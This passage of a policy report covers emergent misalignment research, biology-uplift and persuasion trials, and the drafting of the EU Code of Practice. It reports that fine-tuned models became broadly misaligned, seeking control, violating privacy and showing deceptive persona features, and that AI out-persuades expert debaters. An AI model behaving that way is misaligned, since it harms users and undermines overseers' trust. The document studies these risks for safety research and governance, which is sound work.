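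Further fine-tuning on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Some other bad behaviours didn't fully go away. This repair needs no access to the model's internals, so an outside group could have discovered it. In OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Dupré la Tour examined features that fine-tuning had weakened. Strengthening one of them, an "assistant persona", reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models he tested, but this method does require access to the internals.

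Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, told Quanta Magazine in August 2025 that the finding was clear evidence of a huge alignment problem "that we aren't able to solve". He was too gloomy about this form of misalignment, given what OpenAI had published in June, but he may well be right about misalignment in general. Wang and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that light fine-tuning would fix other kinds.

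### Explanations from open models

People outside OpenAI also studied model internals, using models they could download. Wang and colleagues describe two such projects from the same month as their own. Turner and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. In a 14-billion-weight model, 40% of answers were misaligned and 99% were coherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the effect appeared across three families of open models, and that a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest add-on of new weights one can train, was enough to cause it. Soligo and colleagues found a single direction in the activations that could make a normal model misaligned. Removing it from various misaligned models made them less misaligned.

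Researchers at the University of Bonn have since applied OpenAI's method to four open-weight models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports that fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm and weakened those for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents from an openly available training corpus for text that activates these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Outsiders can't run this search for GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't share its training text.

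Outsiders found this hazard, and both outsiders and company researchers explained it, in overlapping ways. Nobody outside OpenAI can check what it reports about the inside of GPT-4o, but the claim is easier to believe when independent groups find similar features in models that anyone can inspect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites several studies that converge in this way.

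The explanation isn't settled, however. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that the competing accounts are based on different combinations of models and training data, so nobody has tested them against each other. Different training sets also lead to different misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice give harmful recommendations, so a single "evil" direction may be too simple an explanation.

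### Do results on small models carry over?

Schreiber and Goldstein, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, ran the largest test of this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights, on secure and insecure code, and counted the effect only where the version trained on insecure code was significantly worse. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs, and each has more than 200 billion weights. Larger models were more affected overall, with a correlation of 0.67, but a threshold at 200 billion is a guess because the correlation rests on 13 models and mostly on the few largest.

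This seems to contradict Turner and colleagues, who found the effect in tiny models. Much of the difference probably comes from the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they tested got worse on their alignment questions. Some of those questions concern safety and harm, so part of the decline simply reflects what the models were trained on. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that within two older families, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, insecure code causes the effect only in versions built for coding.

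An academic who had fine-tuned a handful of small general-purpose models on insecure code would probably have seen no misalignment and might have concluded that the training was harmless. For this hazard, finding misalignment in a small model is decent evidence that large models are at risk too, but failing to find it is hardly any reassurance.

The remedies may not carry over either. Based on the Qwen coding model, Betley and colleagues doubted that stopping training early would help. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it often does. They saw misalignment emerge in seven runs on code, and in five of them they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of the coding skill. They could never do this in runs on medical advice. OpenAI's API doesn't give customers intermediate copies of the model, so for GPT-4o they slowed the training down instead, which removed about three quarters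 of the misalignment.

The effect persists in the newer models that people have been able to test. Evans (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment*, an April talk, that it was stronger in the newly released GPT-4.1, and the Nature paper reports a rate of about 50% for that model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether different original training data would protect a model. Some of its four models behaved much better before fine-tuning, but all four became misaligned after it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured rates between 27% and 35% in three fine-tuned models, on questions outside the subject of their training.

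None of this shows what would happen with OpenAI's latest models. According to an April 2026 reply on the company's developer forum, reposted as *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), OpenAI's public documentation listed no GPT-5-family model as open to fine-tuning. Ordinary customers therefore couldn't run the experiment on those models.

### What changed afterwards

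OpenAI's documented response was to reproduce the finding, publish its explanation and do follow-up research. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking that training data is correct near the end of training, and they propose monitoring internal features as an early warning. OpenAI says its preliminary methods could develop into such a warning system, but it doesn't describe a test that it had adopted. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend that anyone who fine-tunes a large model test its alignment during training as well as at the end, and that companies selling fine-tuning give customers the intermediate copies and monitoring tools to do so. These recommendations are reasonable first drafts of a norm, and two university researchers could write them without frontier compute, but they can't make a company adopt them.

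How the hazard was found also matters for how outsiders get access. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* says its authors knew of no one who had predicted this kind of behaviour. A researcher who had to name the hazard before getting permission to look for it couldn't have applied. The team found it because they could train a commercial model for one purpose and then ask it about something else.

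OpenAI is now closing that route. On 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to do so, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. On 2 July, OpenAI extended the restriction to organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will extend it to all remaining customers. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. The page gives no reason for the decision and doesn't link it to emergent misalignment. But a university group that has never used the service can no longer repeat the GPT-4o experiment through it.

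## Human trials: measuring AI risk without opening the model

Researchers had to alter a model to find emergent misalignment. Other hazards come from what people can do with a model's help, and researchers can study those by giving people the model and observing them. Two trials from 2026 did this. One compared novices working in a biology laboratory with and without AI, and the other compared AI with skilled humans at changing people's minds. Neither team trained a model or looked at its weights.

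### How much of the risk is in the model

*AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024 by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a case similar to Howard's for looking beyond the model. In one of its examples, a phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too.

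They make a similar point about biological weapons. They argue that information on how to create pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting materials, keeping cells alive in a laboratory and spreading the pathogen. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful regardless of how it is used. They also limit the claim mainly to misuse, so it doesn't apply well to emergent misalignment, which needs no malicious user.

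Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. Safety engineers have long worked on the setting. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of self-driving cars, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas people working on frontier AI usually assess what a model could do anywhere. O'Keefe's position is easier to defend than the title of the essay he was answering, and it is enough for academics, because if part of the risk depends on users, they can measure that part by studying users.

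### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were beating biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by Luca Righetti for the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026). The tests did not measure whether a beginner with such a model could do the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial that tested this. Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Everyone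 had four hours' training in using AI, then 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory. The staff gave them goals but no protocols, and left them to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The warm-up task was measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into plasmids, and getting cells to produce a harmless virus. A fifth task was measuring an amount of RNA. Together the tasks served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

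The main outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was finishing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
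| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in cell culture comes closest (P = 0.059), and it is significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

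### What the trial can exclude

Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded on the main outcome, too few to settle much. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be far harder. At success rates as low as those observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

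They therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). This range makes a fivefold increase very unlikely, but it doesn't exclude a doubling, no effect or a slightly harmful effect. The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86%. Since the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, it deserves less weight than a planned one.

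The estimate is also for an average novice using mid-2025 models. It can't be applied to trained biologists, and the trial left out things a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate steps.

Ruling out a fivefold effect is still useful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters associated a fivefold benefit in a future repeat of the study with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Experts and practised forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, about five times the real figure. Once forecasters had seen the results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together.

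A study done entirely on computers had a very different result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the trials, reports that this study had 57 novices and used models of about the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because one measures accuracy on a screen and the other measures success in a laboratory. But similar models seem to have helped a great deal with the computer tasks and little in the laboratory, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

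### Who ran it, and how they got the models

Most of the twelve authors worked for Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, so this was not a university study. The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of the large AI developers), Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation funded it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which considered the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues write that the funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. A null result suits the developers, so the industry funding is a reason for some caution, although the public registration and blinded judging would have made it hard to bias the result.

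The participants typed questions to the models as any customer would, but the models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers. An outsider can't switch off these filters on a company's service. Staff at all three companies helped with design and operations, according to the paper, but its methods section doesn't explain on what terms they supplied the unfiltered models. So the trial didn't need white-box access, but it needed cooperation that a professor with an ordinary account wouldn't have had.

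### AI against champion debaters

The persuasion experiments needed less from the companies. The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first appeared June 2026) used commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 and steered them with written instructions. Six of its eight authors list a university (Oxford, Stanford or the London School of Economics), though three of those six also list the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which funded the work.

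The team registered four experiments in advance, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Most groups of human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because their best performers could win prizes of up to £1,000.

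AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than members of the public did. It beat the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Coaching 43 of the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap without closing it.

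Slowing the AI down did close the gap. When the team held it to the debaters' typical messages of about 50 words and waits of about 90 seconds, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. An academic could use this to draft a rule, such as a limit on how much a political chatbot may send at once, without knowing anything about the model's weights. The rule would be weak, because a chatbot as persuasive as a coached debating champion could still talk to millions of people.

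In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI by 21.3%.

The effects mostly faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect on opinions and any effect on a new donation were no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to have a conversation with a stranger, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in the opinion experiments, so voters who can close the chat window may be harder to persuade.

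### What academics bring to such trials

Trials like these use methods that medical researchers and social scientists have relied on for decades. Researchers have to assign people at random, fix the main outcome before seeing the data, calculate how many participants to recruit and keep the judges from knowing which treatment each participant received. They also have to protect the participants. The Oxford Internet Institute had its own committee to review the persuasion experiments. Active Site ran its trial without a university by using an outside review board, but many university departments already have the expertise and review procedures these trials need.

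The trials need subject experts too. A computer scientist might not know which laboratory steps beginners tend to fail, or that a fundraising firm's canvassers are a fairer comparison than random survey-takers. Active Site consulted specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security.

Money is less of an obstacle for human trials than for training models. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, which a large research grant could cover. Righetti thinks the shortage is of people, especially those who can run operations, since the trial took four people's full attention for over a year.

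Narayanan and Kapoor add a reason for outsiders to lead. A developer can train its model to refuse if it finds that the model gives dangerous answers. But if it finds that harmless-looking answers add up to a successful attack, it can't fix the problem that way and must admit to selling something attackers can use, so it may prefer not to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that a small number of effective altruism organisations had funded much of the early evidence on biological risk, so outsiders aren't automatically neutral.

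### Results that arrive late

The biology trial finished on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The team gave participants two of them, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, but participants did most of their work with older models. Companies had already replaced the models in the trial by the time the paper came out.

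Some of the novices' failures were due to bad advice from the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts with colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. A lack of hands-on skill therefore wasn't the only thing holding the novices back, which counts against the strong form of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. It also means that nobody should use the 2025 figures to reassure people about a 2026 model. Better advice might still fail to get a beginner through the work, and only another trial can show whether it does.

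Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so they can't use a trial of this size to decide whether to release it. METR's Righetti proposes running one about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. He points out that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards afterwards. A company can't do that for copies of a model whose weights people have already downloaded, because nobody can take them back.

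A developer can start a trial earlier because it has the model before release. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either a pre-launch version of Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result, as Reflection acknowledges. Its evidence came quickly but is much weaker than Active Site's.

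The time between a model's release and published results also varies with the kind of trial. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model that Anthropic released in February 2026, finished their last experiment in May and published in June. Their participants only needed to chat online for ten minutes, which people can do the day after a model comes out. Trials that involve growing cells take longer because the cells need weeks to grow.

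### What safeguards can hide

If a university team repeated the biology trial through ordinary accounts, it might find that AI was no help only because a filter blocked the useful answers. That finding would hold only while the filter worked. Anyone who bypassed the filter or stole the weights would have a more dangerous model than the one the team tested.

Developers can avoid this problem by testing "helpful-only" models, as OpenAI did with emergent misalignment. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts that included a helpful-only model and found no significant benefit. Even Active Site's arrangement may not have been equivalent, because switching off the filters doesn't undo a model's training to refuse.

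An ordinary user account is the right way to test whether a product is safe as sold. But a rule about when a developer must add safeguards has to be based on evidence from the model without those safeguards, and only the developer can supply that evidence for a closed model.

### Who can tell what a capability means

A developer may know everything its model can do and still misjudge how much those abilities matter. On 8 and 9 April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of Middlebury's graduate institute in California, brought more than 100 people from AI companies, universities, governments and the American national laboratories to Asilomar to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. Biologists had debated recombinant DNA there in 1975. A Middlebury alumnus paid for the event in 2026, according to the center's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI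 and WMD* (2026).

In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, the organisers (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argue that companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but experts on weapons and conflict are needed to judge when it becomes a concrete security risk. They want a standing forum where both groups decide which capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits.

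Nuclear weapons show why this is plausible. Even if a model explained weapon design very well, a terrorist group would still lack fissile material and precision manufacturing. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) worry more about technically advanced states that use AI to get past particular bottlenecks, and about leaders who rely on it to interpret warnings of an attack. Testing the model alone would reveal little about either danger. The companies aren't always first, though, since outsiders discovered emergent misalignment.

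*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles that the meeting's secretariat adopted afterwards. One is that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. People who know how such decisions are made can write that principle without access to a model. Another is that developers should assess new capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as risks increase. It specifies no test or threshold, and nothing obliges a developer to show its results to the weapons experts. The organisers plan a second meeting for April 2027.

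## The EU Code of Practice: independent experts write rules for frontier developers

In 2025, a group of outside experts, most of them academics, finished writing the European Union's Code of Practice for frontier developers. The group had no frontier model of its own. Its rules are backed by a law, whereas the principles from the 2026 Asilomar meeting bind nobody.

### From the AI Act to a code

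The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Article 53 sets duties for every company that offers a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

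The Act doesn't specify how to do any of this. Article 56 leaves that to a code of practice, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties in the Act apply to them either way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore goes too far in writing that signatories get a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators will assume they comply with the law.

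### Who drafted it, and how

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on safety. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the safety group on assessing risks, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal chaired the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. Three of their six vice-chairs were also at universities: Marta Ziosi at Oxford, and the doctoral students Anka Reuel at Stanford and Nitarshan Rajkumar at Cambridge.

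The other three vice-chairs came from outside academia. One of them, Markus Anderljung of the research group GovAI, was lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper Howard argued against in 2023.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists expertise, experience and independence, which includes having no financial interests, as the grounds for choosing the chairs. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, the chairs describe themselves as having experience in industry, academia and policymaking, so independence did not rule out past work in industry.

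Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs published a first draft on 14 November and gave participants two weeks to comment. A second draft followed on 19 December. The chairs admitted that month that time was short, and that some passages were unchanged only because they hadn't got to them yet. A third draft followed in March 2025. The Act required a final version by early May, but the chairs didn't finish it until 10 July.

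### Where the technical content came from

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contains boxes of open questions from the chairs. They asked what the tiers of severity for dangerous capabilities should be and whether a standard was already forming. They also asked what the gold standard for a rigorous test was, and whether any method existed for monitoring an open-weight model after release. The people best placed to answer some of these basic questions worked for the companies that the rules would bind.

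The drafters could start from safety frameworks that several large developers had already published, which named dangerous capabilities and promised safeguards for any model that reached them. The first two drafts use the same logic, requiring developers to put particular safeguards in place if a model has a particular capability. The first draft also suggests testing a model during training at every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). That interval appears to be taken directly from Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy. The final text lets each developer set its own intervals.

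Developers also spoke to the drafters directly at a workshop held for them on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, and the chairs led more of these later. Everyone else could submit written comments. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft drew 354. In the second draft, the chairs explain under many of the measures what commenters had objected to and how they revised the text in response.

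Published research supplied much of the rest. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), lists human uplift studies among the ways to test a model, a category that includes trials like the one with novices in a laboratory. It also lists "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. It cites a RAND report on protecting weights from theft.

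The drafters did not know how dangerous the next model would be, and they wrote rules that mostly don't depend on knowing. Each developer sets its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one the model has not reached, and justifies them to the AI Office. Tests must be "at least state-of-the-art", so the standard rises as research improves without anyone rewriting the rule. Because the Code has no figure comparable to the survival limit for weakened bacteria in the 1976 guidelines, developers have a large say in what counts as an acceptable risk. They also do much of the research that determines the state of the art.

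### What the chapter requires

A signatory with a systemic-risk model must write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. California's 2025 law also requires large developers to write a safety framework. Before releasing the model, the signatory must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, then compares the result with risk tiers it has defined itself, leaving a margin for error. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again, or withhold it.

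The developer then sends the AI Office a report with its reasons for releasing the model. The report includes the test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random samples make it harder to show only flattering examples, and someone who has never used the model can read them. The developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to go ahead.

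### How the wording on access changed

The drafters also required developers to have outsiders test their models. The wording that determined how much of a model those outsiders could see changed a good deal.

Under the November 2024 draft, evaluators would get "enough time, model access, and compute budget" to do their work properly. Developers would ensure "sufficient" independent testing before release, then let independent researchers study the model afterwards, with assurances that they wouldn't retaliate against legitimate research. The draft gave no figures and didn't define "enough".

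Some commenters then wanted stricter requirements, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. According to the chairs' account in the European Commission's second draft, developers argued that there were still too few capable assessors, that requiring outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous, and that it might become a "de facto pre-approval regime". The *Position Statement* from the think tank interface called mandatory outside assessment before release arguably the most contentious measure of the process, and defended it against what it described as mounting industry opposition.

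The December draft was a compromise. It limited outside assessment before release to specified cases, and a developer that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own tests. Developers could also disagree with an assessor's conclusions if they reported the disagreement. The draft was more definite than before about research after release, proposing that assessors get access within 30 days of a formal request and be free to publish 60 days after notifying the company.

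Those two periods were "key performance indicators", a type of compliance measure that the chairs dropped in March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final text sets no deadline for granting access after release, but it limits how long a developer can delay publication, normally to 30 business days, about two and a half weeks less than the December draft allowed.

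The July 2025 text is stronger in other respects. Outside evaluation before release is now the default, with two exemptions. One is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The other is for developers that look for qualified evaluators but fail to appoint any, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. Those developers must treat the missing evaluation as a source of extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

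Samwald and colleagues write that "adequate access" for evaluators can include a model's activations, its written-out reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. It can also include gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would alter the output. They qualify all of this with "as appropriate". They give at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate amount of time for most risks and methods.

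### Three levels of access

An evaluator and a company could disagree about what almost every word of that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to make it definite in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. One of the five, Stephen Casper, was at MIT, and the others worked at a fellowship programme and two policy organisations. The team collected the forms of access that appear in companies' published test reports and in research on open-weight models, and sorted them into three levels, each including everything in the one before.

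| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only, but with a helpful-only version, copies from during training, the model's reasoning, and filters that evaluators can switch off | Topics included in and excluded from the training data, standing instructions to the model, a summary of the company's own test results, how well the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
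| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, the probability of each output word, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | Settings and tools used with the model, detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to the filters | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the outside result |

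An evaluator with AL2 access can read a model's probabilities and precisely estimate how often it gives a dangerous answer. This takes far fewer questions than asking repeatedly and counting the answers, which partly makes up for a short testing period. But the probabilities can also reveal details of the model's design that the company wants to keep secret. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk by offering the deeper tools through an API, so that the weights never leave their servers. They consider AL2 clearly within reach today, but know of no outside evaluator who has had AL3 access to a closed model.

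They match the levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. AL1 is the least access they think the Code allows for an outside evaluation. They treat the 20 days as a requirement, but the Code gives the figure as an example, which weakens their case for it. Evaluators also got much less time in practice. They report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and that two of them, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the Code was published. That doesn't prove a breach, since an exemption may have applied, but it makes "best practice" a questionable label for a level that a leading developer wasn't meeting.

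Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they had only public information about what companies provide, and that people can reasonably read the Code differently. Their levels have no legal force, but they give evaluators something precise to ask for, and developing them didn't require a frontier model.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's page listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies to which the safety chapter may never apply. No Chinese developer was on the list, although Chinese companies make some of the most capable open-weight models.

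xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's copyright and transparency requirements. In a post on X in July 2025, the company said it supported AI safety but thought other parts of the Act and the Code would badly harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that month that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can't use the Code as a simpler way to show compliance, and it isn't bound by the Code's specific promises, including those on access for outsiders.

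### Too close to the companies, or unworkable

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track corporate lobbying, complained that large developers had privileged access to the drafters through separate workshops, while other participants had only much larger meetings. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did little to dispel this suspicion when she called the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", as quoted in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article from the AI, Data & Analytics Network.

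Supporters of the workshops can argue that developers had information the chairs couldn't get elsewhere, and that rules written without knowing how companies test models might fail in practice. All participants could also comment on the published drafts. But a drafter who has never run a frontier model can't easily check a claim that some test is too expensive or would expose trade secrets. The access gap matters most for rule-writing when drafters have to judge such claims, and meeting developers separately makes the problem worse unless someone present can contradict them.

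The companies didn't get their way on outside evaluation. They opposed a mandate and won a softer version in December, but the July version was broader and included access to models without safeguards. This is one measure among many. The code also lost figures along with the performance indicators, which made it vaguer in detail even as it became stricter in principle.

Kaplan's complaint that the Code exceeds the Act has some basis here. Article 55 requires developers to test their models but doesn't mention outside evaluators. They appear only in recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which calls for "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. A company could read this as a free choice, but the chairs read it as requiring outside evaluators when the risk is high enough, and told developers that the exemptions were in line with that reading.

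Charnock and colleagues also addressed the fear of a pre-approval regime. An outside assessor has no veto, because the company makes the final decision and only has to explain it. That should reassure developers, though it will disappoint anyone who hoped an independent evaluator could stop a release. They acknowledge, however, that a model can change so much during 20 business days of testing that the evaluators report on a different version from the one the company releases.

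### What gives the Code force

The Commission can fine companies, whereas the NIH could withhold grants. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties did. These powers include requesting information, gaining access to models and recalling them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

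The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models or for refusing access to a model. It can fine Meta for failing to do what the Act requires, but not for ignoring the Code itself.

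Article 92 of the Act contains the power that matters most to outside researchers. The Commission may evaluate a model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or if the company's documents aren't enough to determine whether the company complies. It can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf.

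Some of these experts can come from a scientific panel of up to 60 people, which the Act sets up to advise the AI Office. Members must have up-to-date technical expertise and be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert", which may lead to an evaluation. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer.

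### Whether academics can use it

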